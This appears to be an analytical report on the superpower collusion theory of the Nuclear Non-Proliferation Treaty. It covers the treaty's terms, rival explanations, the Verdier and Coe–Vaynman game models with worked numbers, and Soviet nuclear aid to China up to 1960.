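# Superpower collusion and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: the theory, its evidence and its use for AI

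## The treaty and the rival explanations of why states joined it

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's governments have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began drafting it in the mid-1960s, worried that many more states would follow China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Delegates at the negotiations expected far more nuclear powers than have emerged. *Durable institution under fire?* (Gibbons and Herzog, 2022) counts nine nuclear-armed states, compared with more than thirty that have explored the option at some time.

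Scholars disagree about why the number of nuclear-armed states stayed so low. One explanation, which political scientists call superpower collusion, is that the two superpowers, enemies in almost everything else, worked together to keep the bomb from other states, partly in secret and sometimes against their own allies. Others think that states gave up nuclear weapons because the treaty offered them enough in return, that the nuclear powers imposed the treaty on everyone else, or that the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons mostly by itself.

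### What the treaty requires

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. A state that tested later, as India did in 1974, can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which requires giving up its weapons.

Articles I and II impose nearly matching obligations. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", including allies, and may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive such weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Article I does not prohibit one nuclear-weapon state from assisting another's programme, provided that no weapons change hands.

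Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are inspections and accounting meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons, and they cover all such material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The nuclear-weapon states accept no equivalent duty. However, no member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

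Articles IV and VI contain most of what the states without nuclear weapons received. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. *The Nuclear Club*, Hunt's history of the treaty's making, points out that this left states free to build uranium-enrichment and plutonium-reprocessing plants under safeguards, which can bring a country most of the way to a bomb. Article V promised cheap nuclear explosions for civil purposes, but it no longer has any practical effect. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons 2021) describes it as a watered-down response to demands for a real disarmament commitment.

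Article X lets a member withdraw if the member itself decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and name the events. The same article set a term of twenty-five years, after which a conference had to decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

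The treaty sets no penalty for cheating. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, counts referral to the Security Council among the treaty's own threats, but the power to refer a violator comes from the IAEA's statute, not the treaty. The treaty also does not require any state to punish a country that declines to join. If anyone forced reluctant states to join or comply, they acted outside the treaty, and we cannot tell from its text alone who did.

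### Members, signatories and abstainers

Gibbons reported in 2021 that all but five of the world's states were parties to the treaty, which comes to about 190 states. India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed. North Korea joined and then announced its withdrawal. The fifth was South Sudan, which became a country only in 2011.

These numbers are impressive, but they measure how many states joined the treaty, which is different from how many abstained from nuclear weapons. A government that signs only declares an intention. The treaty binds it once it ratifies and deposits its ratification with Washington, London or Moscow, the three depositaries. A state that joins later can do both steps at once, by accession. Hunt counts fifty-five signatories on the first day, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1970 because the three depositaries and forty other states had to ratify it first.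 A country could sign under pressure or for show and then delay ratification for years.

Membership in the treaty is also an imperfect guide to whether a state abstained from nuclear weapons. Gibbons names North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran as regimes that pursued proliferation activities in recent decades, and all four had joined the treaty. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Cuba stayed outside it for decades and never built a bomb. South Africa built bombs as a non-member, dismantled them, and then joined.

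Hunt notes that most of the 124 countries in the UN in 1968 had little chance of amassing the material for a bomb. Verdier lists Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the quick ratifiers, and thinks that some countries in their position would have settled for much less than the treaty offered. Bolivia's ratification is therefore very weak evidence for any theory of why nuclear weapons did not spread. Such a theory has to explain the thirty-odd states that seriously considered building them, and it explains almost nothing if it fits only the other 160.

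### Four explanations

The dispute is as old as the treaty. On 26 April 1968 the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, presented the draft to a committee there as serving nonproliferation, peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament. According to Hunt, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the committee that afternoon that the predominant motive for the treaty was to close every channel to the bomb.

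Goldberg's version grew into the *grand bargain*, the view that the have-nots joined because they gained enough from the deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) reasons that nobody could force the nuclear states to disarm or the rest to renounce the right to build, so the rules had to serve the core interests of both. The have-nots gained technology and disarmament talks from the nuclear powers, and they also benefited from one another's promises, especially those of their neighbours. Gibbons cites a 1962 UN inquiry that identified this reciprocity as a driving force. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that his country could build weapons quickly and had no wish to, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. If the bargain explains restraint, then capable states should have joined without pressure, rivals should have joined at about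 the same time, and loyalty should weaken when others break their side. Kaplow (2014) turns the last prediction into a testable hypothesis that members' compliance with an agreement based on reciprocity should follow the regime's track record. The disarmament half of the bargain already looks doubtful on this test, because Verdier says the superpowers never delivered on it, and membership kept growing anyway. That objection is much weaker against the idea that states joined in return for their neighbours' promises.

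Critics in 1968 saw the treaty as a *cartel*, in which the nuclear powers had written rules to preserve their own advantage and were imposing them on everyone else. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, accused Washington, London and Moscow of plotting a new colonialism. India's delegate V. C. Trivedi complained of "atomic apartheid" in peaceful development. The text gives the critics some support, since Article VIII lets any nuclear-weapon state that is a party veto an amendment, including one that would affect its own status. But unequal terms do not show that states accepted them under duress. If they had, one would expect reluctance across the membership, late accessions that followed pressure, and departures whenever the pressure eased. The first-day signatures and the General Assembly's large vote in June 1968 to commend the treaty fit this pattern poorly. Hunt's explanation is that many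 small states wanted the superpowers to keep stronger neighbours in check. These states could therefore want to prevent new nuclear powers even if they resented the privileges of the existing ones.

The *collusion* theory borrows from both. In its best-known version, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that wide nonproliferation was possible only if the superpowers jointly coerced some states, and that this was feasible only because most states complied willingly. They call this "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain third states. Working together let the superpowers share the burden and protected each from being exploited by the other. If the theory is right, the record should show private consultation about particular countries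 and pressure on a small number of targets. Each superpower should have pressed its own clients (states that depended on it for protection, arms, trade or technology), and neither should have sheltered or supplied a state that the other was pressuring. Coe and Vaynman say that until well into the 1960s each side still saw advantages in letting some of its clients have the bomb, so there should be little joint pressure before then.

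People often use the same name for a broader claim, that states in general joined because the superpowers cooperated. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a policy brief from January 2026, can be read this way when it says that superpower cooperation "historically underpinned" the whole regime. Coe and Vaynman's argument does not depend on so strong a claim. Mexico's willing ratification counts against the broad claim but is what their narrower one requires. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews of this literature, the historian Leopoldo Nuti raises a more awkward objection by questioning the direction of cause. He argues that once the Soviet Union could strike American territory, both sides had to stabilise Europe, and above all keep Germany from getting the bomb, and that nonproliferation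 resulted partly from that settlement. On his reading, the cooperation was real, but the fear of nuclear-armed allies did not produce it.

The remaining explanation gives Moscow little or no role. The historian Francis Gavin calls American policies to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among friends and enemies alike "strategies of inhibition", and suggests that they may be a key variable in many outcomes since 1945. The political scientist Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and Fuhrmann (2019) discuss in a roundtable, is a central work on how effective American policy has been. If *US pressure alone* explains restraint, then restraint should track how much a state depended on Washington, whatever the Soviets were doing, and should weaken as American leverage declines. Bell et al. (2023) argue that this decline is now under way and that the United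 States will have to "pay more" for future deals. The hard cases for this explanation are Soviet clients, over whom Washington had little leverage. Julia Macdonald objects in the review forum that Gavin's list of inhibiting policies, which runs from civilian nuclear cooperation to stationing American nuclear weapons on allied soil, is so long that it is unclear what would fall outside it. If the list covers nearly every American policy, the explanation becomes difficult to refute.

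Domestic politics and norms against the bomb are further explanations, and Gibbons gives real weight to the norms. Nuti quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that different historical cases are best explained by different causal models. This seems right, so comparing the explanations is largely a matter of counting how many of the thirty-odd serious candidates needed pushing and identifying who pushed them.

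### Threats, denial and protection

That count uses "pressure" for three different things. A superpower can threaten a state with harm, such as sanctions or a cut in aid. It can deny the state nuclear fuel, equipment or know-how. Or it can offer protection on the condition that the state stays non-nuclear. Real cases combine these. When South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have let it separate plutonium for a bomb, the United States (in Verdier's account) threatened to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment to a reactor under construction and promised to keep its military presence in the country.

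The instruments need different amounts of help from the rival superpower. A threat loses much of its force if the target can turn to the rival for support, so it works best when the rival does not intervene. Denial requires the rival to restrict its own sales too, since one willing seller can undo it. Verdier writes that the United States and the Soviet Union had a de facto monopoly on the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977. They used it to close a loophole in the treaty that let non-members import nuclear goods by accepting safeguards on a single plant. Both insisted that non-members accept the same comprehensive safeguards as members. Neither could have closed the loophole alone while the other kept selling on easier terms.

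Conditional protection needs little if any cooperation from the rival superpower. If anything, hostility strengthens it, because the American guarantee was worth more to West Germany the greater the Soviet threat. In the summer of 1968 the Johnson administration repeated its commitments to NATO members and Japan and, according to Hunt, made plain that the nuclear umbrella depended on their staying non-nuclear. An ally that abstained under those terms is evidence of American influence, but not of collusion unless Moscow also did something. Even the American influence is hard to break down. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, asks how much of West German or South Korean restraint to credit to the guarantee itself and how much to the US troops who made it believable.

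Soviet protection may have worked in a similar way. Verdier claims that North Korea, Iraq and Iran sped up their nuclear programmes because Soviet security assurances faded in the late 1980s and Russia withdrew them in 1991. This is plausible for North Korea, a treaty ally of Moscow, but doubtful for Iran, which had no Soviet guarantee to lose.

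## How the collusion theory works

A theory of superpower collusion has to explain why a great power would go to the expense of keeping other states from getting the bomb, and why it would trust its main enemy to do the same. Daniel Verdier's 2008 article addresses the first question. It treats the nuclear powers as a single actor and works out which states that actor should pay, which it should threaten and which it should give up on. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's 2015 article addresses trust, which Verdier deliberately left out.

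### Paying and punishing

Verdier borrows his set-up from the economics of contracts, in which a *principal* offers terms and an *agent* accepts or refuses them. His principal is the group of nuclear powers, at first the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. His agents are all other countries, which he arranges in pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina.

Each rival would like to be the only one with the bomb. Verdier writes z for the intensity of the rivalry and c for the cost of building weapons. A state that arms alone gains z − c, and a state that abstains while its rival arms loses z. If neither arms, both get 0. If both arm, neither gains an advantage and each loses c. Whenever z is larger than c, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed.

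The principal then offers every state a contract with three terms: a payment a for joining and disarming, a sanction d for staying out, and a sanction s for joining and then cheating. Verdier assumes that everyone knows everyone else's z and c, and that the agents believe the principal's promises and threats.

Consider a state whose rival has joined and is complying. If the state joins too, it receives a. If it stays out and arms, it gets z − c and suffers the sanction d. It therefore joins if

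a ≥ z − c − d.

If the rival has refused and is arming, joining gives the state a − z and staying out gives it −c − d. Joining is at least as good when a − z ≥ −c − d. Adding z to both sides gives a ≥ z − c − d, the same condition as before.

With z = 5 and c = 2, arming is worth 3 to the state, so the payment and the sanction must total at least 3. The principal could pay 3 and threaten nothing, or pay 1 and threaten harm worth 2. In the second case the state gets 1 by joining and 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 by staying out, so it is just willing to join. A state with z = 1 would join even if it had to pay a little to do so. Verdier's example is Saint Lucia, which has little interest in nuclear weapons.

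Deterring a member from cheating can take stronger incentives than getting it to join. A cheating state arms in secret, keeps the payment a if inspectors miss the violation, and suffers a sanction s if they find it. Inspectors miss it with probability q. If the state's rival complies, cheating is worth z − c + qa − (1 − q)s and complying is worth a. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if a + s ≥ (z − c)/(1 − q). In the same example, if inspectors miss half of all violations, the payment and the sanction for cheating must total at least 6, twice what it took to get the state to join. With a payment of 1, the sanction for cheating must be at least 5.

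Verdier also finds that if a principal punishes outsiders more harshly, it has to impose harsher penalties on members that cheat. Tougher sanctions on outsiders bring in states that never wanted to join, and let the principal offer its members less. These members have little to lose if they are caught cheating, unless the penalty for cheating also rises.

The joining condition does not depend on the rival's choice, which is odd for a theory of local arms races. Arming is worth z − c whether or not the rival arms, so a state gains no extra reason to join when its rival joins. Verdier nevertheless expects countries to join together with their neighbours. This expectation is probably historically accurate, as Sweden's concern about West Germany suggests, but it does not follow from the algebra.

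### Why some states got a treaty and others a private deal

A treaty offers every member the same terms, so the principal must set the reward high enough to attract the most reluctant state it wants to join. The other members then receive more than they needed to join. Separate deals avoid this waste, but each one requires its own negotiation.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that five states need payments of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that every agreement costs 2 to negotiate, whatever its size. A single treaty for all five must pay each state 5, for a total cost of 27. Five separate deals cost 25. A treaty for the three cheapest states, with separate deals for the other two, costs 24. If the principal values each state's disarmament at 6, it will not make a deal with the most expensive state, because that deal costs 7.

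Verdier therefore sorts states into three groups. States with weak reasons to arm join on the treaty's terms alone. States with stronger reasons also need a side deal, usually a security guarantee. States with the strongest reasons stay outside and suffer sanctions, because nobody is willing to give them what they would demand for joining. Verdier contrasts Norway, which ruled out nuclear weapons once it was in NATO, with Sweden, which had no such guarantee and kept a weapons programme until 1972. His clearest example of exclusion is India, which wanted the nuclear powers to disarm. Verdier argues that they could not do so without weakening the guarantees that kept states such as Norway non-nuclear. On this view, India's demand was too great partly because meeting it would have driven other members out of the treaty.

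The groups are less clear-cut when Verdier assigns countries to them. He says American diplomacy played an important part in South Africa's disarmament, which suggests a side deal. He also lists South Africa among the states that neither the treaty nor private bargaining could attract for decades, and later among those that joined in the 1990s with no incentives beyond the treaty's own. A country can move between groups as its circumstances change, but if we can assign it to a group only after we know what it did, the grouping describes its behaviour without explaining it.

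### Verdier's test on membership data

To test the model statistically, Verdier examined how long countries took to ratify the treaty. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much a characteristic raises or lowers the chance that a country that has not yet ratified will do so at any moment. His main estimates cover 157 countries, 151 of which ratified, and leave out the five nuclear-weapon states.

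A country in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than a similar country without such a rivalry. A defence guarantee from either superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, were slower to ratify. American aid had little effect on the rate. The number of countries that had already ratified had no noticeable effect, which counts against the idea that governments joined to conform.

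The result for guarantees depends on how Verdier treats Latin America. Members of the Rio Pact, a mutual-defence treaty between the United States and Latin American states, ratified at a rate 57 per cent lower than other countries. His first test did not account for this, and neither rivalry nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect. Both effects appeared after he looked at the data more closely and added a separate variable for the pact. He admits he has no ready explanation for the exception, other than a "love-hate relation" between the United States and its traditional zone of influence. The exception is awkward for any theory in which dependence on a superpower produces compliance, because few regions depended more on the United States.

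Verdier also found that countries ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. He attributes this to a breakdown in cooperation among the suppliers of nuclear fuel and equipment, which weakened the penalty for staying out. In the earlier example, a state that would join for a payment of 1 under a threat of 2 stays out once the threat disappears. His explanation fits the joining condition but fits the rest of the model less well, because a rational principal would have raised its payments to make up for the weaker threat, and Verdier acknowledges that the superpowers did not. Ratifications would have slowed even under constant pressure, because most of the states with no interest in the bomb had joined by 1977. Verdier's controls for rivalry, wealth and size only partly deal with this.

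None of this shows whether the superpowers colluded. Verdier counts American and Soviet guarantees together, and allies would have ratified early even if each superpower had acted only for its own reasons. The test is better evidence that reluctant states needed something beyond the treaty than that Washington and Moscow agreed to supply it.

Vaynman doubts that the nuclear assistance promised in the treaty worked as a reward for joining. She reviews new histories of the treaty in *Forum, No. 8* (2015), by Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, and takes up the historian Dane Swango's argument that American nuclear assistance did not depend on membership. The treaty mostly promised what the United States was already doing, and did not rule out similar help for states that stayed outside. In Verdier's model, a reward that a state receives either way cancels out of the comparison between joining and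 staying out, so the sanction on outsiders must cover the whole of z − c. Swango also pointed out that access to nuclear technology appealed mainly to states that lacked it, whereas Washington was worried about the states that already had it. Verdier could reply that the superpowers later demanded stricter safeguards from non-members, but in that case the supply of nuclear goods worked as a threat against outsiders and hardly as a reward for members.

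### Two superpowers that could cheat each other

Verdier acknowledges that he leaves relations among the nuclear powers out of his model. He assumes that they act as one because they face the same choice repeatedly, and he does not model that process either. This is a strong assumption for a group that included the United States and the Soviet Union in the middle of the Cold War.

Coe and Vaynman drop the assumption. Their game has two superpowers and many other states, some of which are clients of a superpower. The other states each choose whether to seek nuclear weapons. Each superpower chooses whether to tolerate its clients' programmes, and perhaps help them, or to take on the burden of stopping them.

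The other states differ in what they would do if everyone else abstained. Most prefer a world in which few states have the bomb to one in which many do, even though this means going without it themselves. A few, the *spoilers*, would seek it anyway. Here the theory differs from Verdier's algebra, in which a state's reason to arm is the same whatever its rival does. Hal Brands, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, stresses that a government will hold back only if it believes that the great powers will also stop its competitors. If he is right, coercing one spoiler can lead several other states to hold back without being threatened.

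A superpower might still prefer *selective proliferation*, which means letting its own allies have nuclear weapons while opposing everyone else's. A nuclear-armed ally strengthens the alliance but is harder to control, because it depends less on its protector. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers underrated this loss of influence until they experienced it with France and China.

The following example shows how the choice works. Its numbers are this report's, not Coe and Vaynman's. Suppose a superpower gains 3 from arming a client but loses 1 in influence by doing so, and loses 4 if the other side's client is armed. The middle column below gives the superpower's payoffs in this case. The last column gives its payoffs when the loss of influence rises to 4 and everything else stays the same.

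| What happens | Payoff if lost influence costs 1 | Payoff if lost influence costs 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| It arms a client and the rival does not | 2 | −1 |
| Neither arms a client | 0 | 0 |
| Both arm a client | −2 | −5 |
| The rival arms a client and it does not | −4 | −4 |

When the penalty for lost influence is 1, a superpower does better by arming its client whatever the rival does, because 2 is better than 0 and −2 is better than −4. Both therefore arm and get −2, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Each side fears being exploited, because a superpower that holds its own clients back and then finds that the other has been arming its clients gets −4, the worst result in the column.

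Repeated dealings can solve this problem, as Verdier assumes. Suppose that each superpower holds back as long as the other does, and arms its clients permanently after any breach. A superpower that breaks the understanding gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so a breach does not pay if it cares at least half as much about each round as about the one before. If lost influence costs 2 instead of 1, the required weight on the future falls from a half to a quarter. Cooperation thus becomes easier to sustain well before either superpower would hold back on its own. Cooperation also requires each side to find out fairly quickly what the other is doing, which gives enemies a good reason to consult privately about particular countries.

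With a cost of 4, restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does, since 0 is better than −1 and −4 is better than −5. The superpowers no longer need an agreement to stop them from giving their clients nuclear weapons. This is a difficulty for the theory, because if each side has decided that nuclear-armed clients are not worth having, it is unclear what is left for them to collude about.

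The answer has to be enforcement. A superpower loses almost nothing by declining to give away bombs, but stopping a determined client from building its own may mean withholding arms or aid and damaging the alliance. Each superpower would prefer that the other do this, and each might be tempted to befriend a state that the other had just punished. The table covers only the decision to arm a client. Even once that decision is easy, one superpower can still exploit the other by leaving it to do the coercing.

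### Why there can be only a few spoilers

Enforcement takes more resources with each state the superpowers have to stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stopping one spoiler takes resources worth 2 and that a world with few nuclear powers is worth 10 to each superpower. Stopping three spoilers would take 6, or 3 from each superpower if they share the burden equally. Stopping thirty would take 60, which is more than their combined benefit of 20, so they would be better off letting the weapons spread. The superpowers break even at ten spoilers if they act together, and one acting alone breaks even at five.

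The example also shows when a second superpower is necessary. With eight spoilers, neither superpower could stop them all alone, so both must contribute. With four, either could stop them all alone if the other stayed neutral. But if the rival protected the targets and raised the resources needed to stop each one to 5 units, a lone superpower could stop only two. Soviet cooperation could therefore have mattered even where Moscow coerced no one and only refrained from helping the target.

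Ignoring a spoiler can take more resources than stopping it. Suppose there are three spoilers, each taking 2 units of resources to stop, and the superpowers ignore one of them. If two of its neighbours then decide they need weapons too, the superpowers have four states to stop instead of three, and the total rises from 6 to 8. Verdier's model leaves out this effect because it puts each country in a single pair, and the rival's choice does not change the country's reasons for joining. He can therefore treat excluding a few difficult states as an ordinary part of an efficient system. In Coe and Vaynman's account, a state that gets away with building the bomb weakens the expectation on which everyone else's restraint depends. Pakistan's pursuit of the bomb alongside India's seems to fit their account better than his, although a single pair of old enemies is not enough evidence to decide between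 them.

"Coercion" in this theory seldom means war. Nicholas Miller, another reviewer in Gavin and colleagues, points out that states have very rarely fought preventive wars to keep others from acquiring nuclear weapons. The superpowers relied mostly on measures short of war, which is one reason the burden of coercing each target could stay low enough for the theory to work.

Coe and Vaynman conclude from their theory that the nonproliferation regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found otherwise. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the regime. One of the earlier studies, by Jo and Gartzke, measured the regime's strength by the total number of ratifications and found no relation to whether states sought weapons. Verdier objects that they tested only the treaty and attributed security guarantees to power politics rather than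 to the regime. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the number of ratifications is also a poor measure because most of the states it counts needed no persuading to forgo nuclear weapons, and the regime mainly affected the few that did.

### What would refute it

The theory combines willing compliance with coercion, and evidence could undermine either half. If archives showed that most of the capable states gave up their programmes only after threats, enforcement would have been too great a burden by the theory's own reasoning, and the cartel view would fit better. If most serious candidates stopped without outside pressure, coercion was unnecessary and the grand bargain would be enough to explain their restraint.

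Collusion can be tested more directly. Repeated cases after 1968 in which Moscow protected a state that Washington was pressing, or the reverse, would contradict Coe and Vaynman's theory. It would also count against the theory if Soviet clients had abstained while Moscow did nothing, or if American pressure had worked equally well with or without Soviet help. Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply, and report that the data support their predictions.

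The theory is hard to refute in practice. If the cooperation was secret, a lack of public evidence proves little. Spoilers are hard to count because a government that gives way to a quiet threat can look the same as one that never wanted the bomb. Evidence about the Soviet side is especially thin. Vaynman herself, reviewing the new histories, complains that they contain little about the USSR and asks whether Argentina and Brazil ever considered turning to it as a supplier.

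The theory is also imprecise about the loss of influence. Miller observes that the superpowers did not build a strong regime in the 1950s, when their nuclear lead was greatest, and acted only after shocks such as China's test. This looks to him like great powers "learning on the job". Coe and Vaynman can account for the delay, because they think experience changed how the superpowers viewed armed allies. But if we infer that view from the policies it is supposed to explain, the theory can fit a policy change at any date. It needs evidence that leaders in Washington and Moscow came to see armed allies as a problem before they changed their policies.

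In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, Julia Macdonald questions how far Coe and Vaynman's model, which they designed for a world with two superpowers, applies to a world with one. With the invented numbers above, removing one superpower could make enforcement harder or easier, because there is one fewer to help with it but also one fewer to shelter the targets.

### States that are neither nuclear nor non-nuclear

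Leopoldo Nuti makes the more basic objection that Coe and Vaynman divide the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states and ignore everything in between. Much of nuclear history involves states in between. A government can build enrichment or reprocessing plants under safeguards and stop short of a weapon, either because it has no further ambitions or because it wants to keep the option open. Specialists call the capability *latency* and the deliberate use of it *hedging*. Francis Gavin notes in his introduction to the 2015 forum that states did this routinely.

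The United States failed to prevent Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons. Rabinowitz and Miller have documented that it then reached understandings with each of them that they would not test a device or openly declare what they had. A model that classes enforcement only as success or failure would count all three cases as failures. For the American officials involved, they were second-best outcomes that were still worth pursuing, because an open test might have pushed other states to follow.

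Nuti adds that both superpowers relaxed their opposition to the same kind of behaviour when something else seemed more urgent. India's criticism of the treaty irritated the Soviet Union in 1967 and 1968, when Moscow feared it might encourage West Germany to stay out. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, by which time West Germany had signed and a stronger India might help to balance China. Nuti draws here on research by the historian Balazs Szalontai, and finds a similar pattern in American policy.

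Nuti's objection matters less for the central claim about the number of nuclear-armed states. Explaining why there are nine of them and not thirty only requires separating states with the bomb from states without it, and a state that stopped one step short still counts as one without. The objection is more serious for the argument about how much effort enforcement takes. A superpower that can settle for a delay, or for a promise not to test, has easier options than the theory allows, and could cope with more spoilers than a simple count suggests. Hedging also makes it harder to tell who was coerced. A government that stops at a reprocessing plant may have given in to pressure, or may already have had as much nuclear capability as it wanted.

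## 1955–1985: Soviet nuclear aid to China and control of Eastern Europe

The collusion theory holds only if Soviet leaders came to see nuclear-armed allies as a problem and then kept their client states from building nuclear weapons. The main evidence that they changed their minds is that the Soviet Union helped China towards a bomb under Mao Zedong for several years and then stopped. It also built reactors for six Eastern European allies, none of which built a bomb.

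### Why Khrushchev helped Mao

Stalin offered China nuclear protection but did not share the technology. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, reports that in early 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet nuclear test and indicated that Soviet weapons could protect China too. Mao's visit strengthened his wish for nuclear weapons of his own. In October 1954 he asked Nikita Khrushchev, who was still competing for the Soviet leadership, to help him get them. Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on China's economy and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor for training scientists.

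On 15 January 1955 the Chinese party leaders approved a plan for nuclear weapons. Two days later the Soviet government announced that it would help China and several East European countries with peaceful atomic energy. Mao treated China's peaceful programme as the first stage of a military one. Under that year's agreements, Soviet geologists helped look for uranium, on which China had first claim, and Soviet engineers designed a heavy-water research reactor. Many Chinese physicists trained at Dubna, a joint institute near Moscow. When Chinese officials said openly that they wanted to learn how to make bomb material, the Soviet side declined to respond.

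In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and Mao quickly backed him. Soviet officials, who had stalled on Chinese requests for months, agreed within weeks to negotiate on atomic bombs and missiles. Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev was rewarding Mao for his support. They infer this mainly from the timing, which fits well, but cite no document in which Khrushchev gives that reason. Chinese backing was also useful abroad. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* notes that China publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, while pushing ahead with its own weapons programme.

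### What the 1957 agreement promised and delivered

On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union and China signed an agreement on new technology for national defence. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. It also promised sample missiles and help designing a test site. The Soviet official Mikhail Pervukhin told the Chinese delegation that Moscow had never offered such an agreement before.

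The Soviet Union delivered much of this aid. By the summer of 1958 China had a working 7-megawatt reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. A shipment of R-2 missiles filled sixty railway cars and came with Soviet instructors to train Chinese crews. Russian sources put the number of Soviet specialists in the nuclear programme at 640, but a former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than a thousand in his ministry alone.

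The aid had limits even then. The R-2 had already left Soviet service. Soviet weapons designers were allowed to lecture only on the 1951 bomb, and each only on the part he was responsible for. Moscow refused to provide technical material on nuclear submarines and did not hand over the technology of the diffusion barrier, the porous membrane that an enrichment plant needs to separate uranium isotopes. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's programme, thought the Soviets meant to stay well ahead of China. Khrushchev later claimed to have kept no secrets from China, but Shen and Xia call this an exaggeration.

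### The refusal of 1959

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The United States protected Taiwan, so the shelling risked a war that might have drawn in the Soviet Union, China's ally. During the same crisis China obtained an unexploded American-made Sidewinder missile. The Chinese put off Soviet requests to examine it, and when they handed it over, the sensor that guided it was missing. Khrushchev withheld material on the newer R-12 missile in retaliation.

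The shelling of Jinmen probably did more to change Khrushchev's mind about the aid than Mao's talk of surviving a nuclear war. Mao shocked Khrushchev in November 1957 by telling a conference in Moscow that half of mankind might die in such a war and the rest would be socialist, but the aid continued for another year. According to the Wilson Center, the Chinese ambassador had told a Soviet official as early as 1955 that China could withstand 100 million casualties in an American nuclear attack. Soviet diplomats collected examples of such remarks after the specialists had left in 1960, when Moscow wanted to justify its quarrel with China.

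The Soviet Union delayed sending the model bomb before refusing to send it. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for it, then said the storeroom was not secure enough. The model stayed under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year, pending an order to send it. Then, in a *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June, the Soviet leaders told Beijing that they would not send it for the time being. They were negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain in Geneva, and feared that the talks would collapse if the West learned of the transfer. They expected to reconsider in about two years. Until then, their experts would go on helping China to produce fissionable material, and Soviet weapons would protect the whole socialist camp.

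In August 1963 the Chinese government publicly accused Moscow of having plotted with the United States against China since 1959. The letter gives this charge some support. In it, the Soviet leaders put an agreement with Washington ahead of a promise to an ally, and warned that a later Chinese test could give the West grounds to abandon a test ban. But they also worried that the Americans would find out about the promise, and they would have had less to hide if the two superpowers had already been coordinating against China. Moscow seems to have made the decision alone, although the prospect of an agreement with Washington gave it more reason to stop the aid.

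Some Soviet assistance continued after the refusal. Khrushchev had approved missile sales to the Chinese navy a few months earlier, and he sent more specialists in military technology that September. But after an angry meeting between the two leaderships in October 1959, Soviet officials delayed or declined Chinese nuclear requests and tightened their secrecy rules. By 23 August 1960, all the Soviet specialists in China's nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

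### What China could still build

The Soviet Union had promised help with thirty nuclear-industrial projects. Shen and Xia report that nine were complete in September 1960, and that nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over, but they had mines, trained people, a research reactor and a partly equipped enrichment plant at Lanzhou. On 16 October 1964 they exploded a bomb made with enriched uranium.

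Shen and Xia think that China could not have tested in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the withdrawal slowed it down. According to the 1959 letter, Soviet experts thought that China needed at least two more years to produce fissionable material, so mid-1961 at the earliest. Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in early 1964. The withdrawal may therefore have delayed China by up to roughly two and a half years, or less if the Soviet estimate was optimistic.

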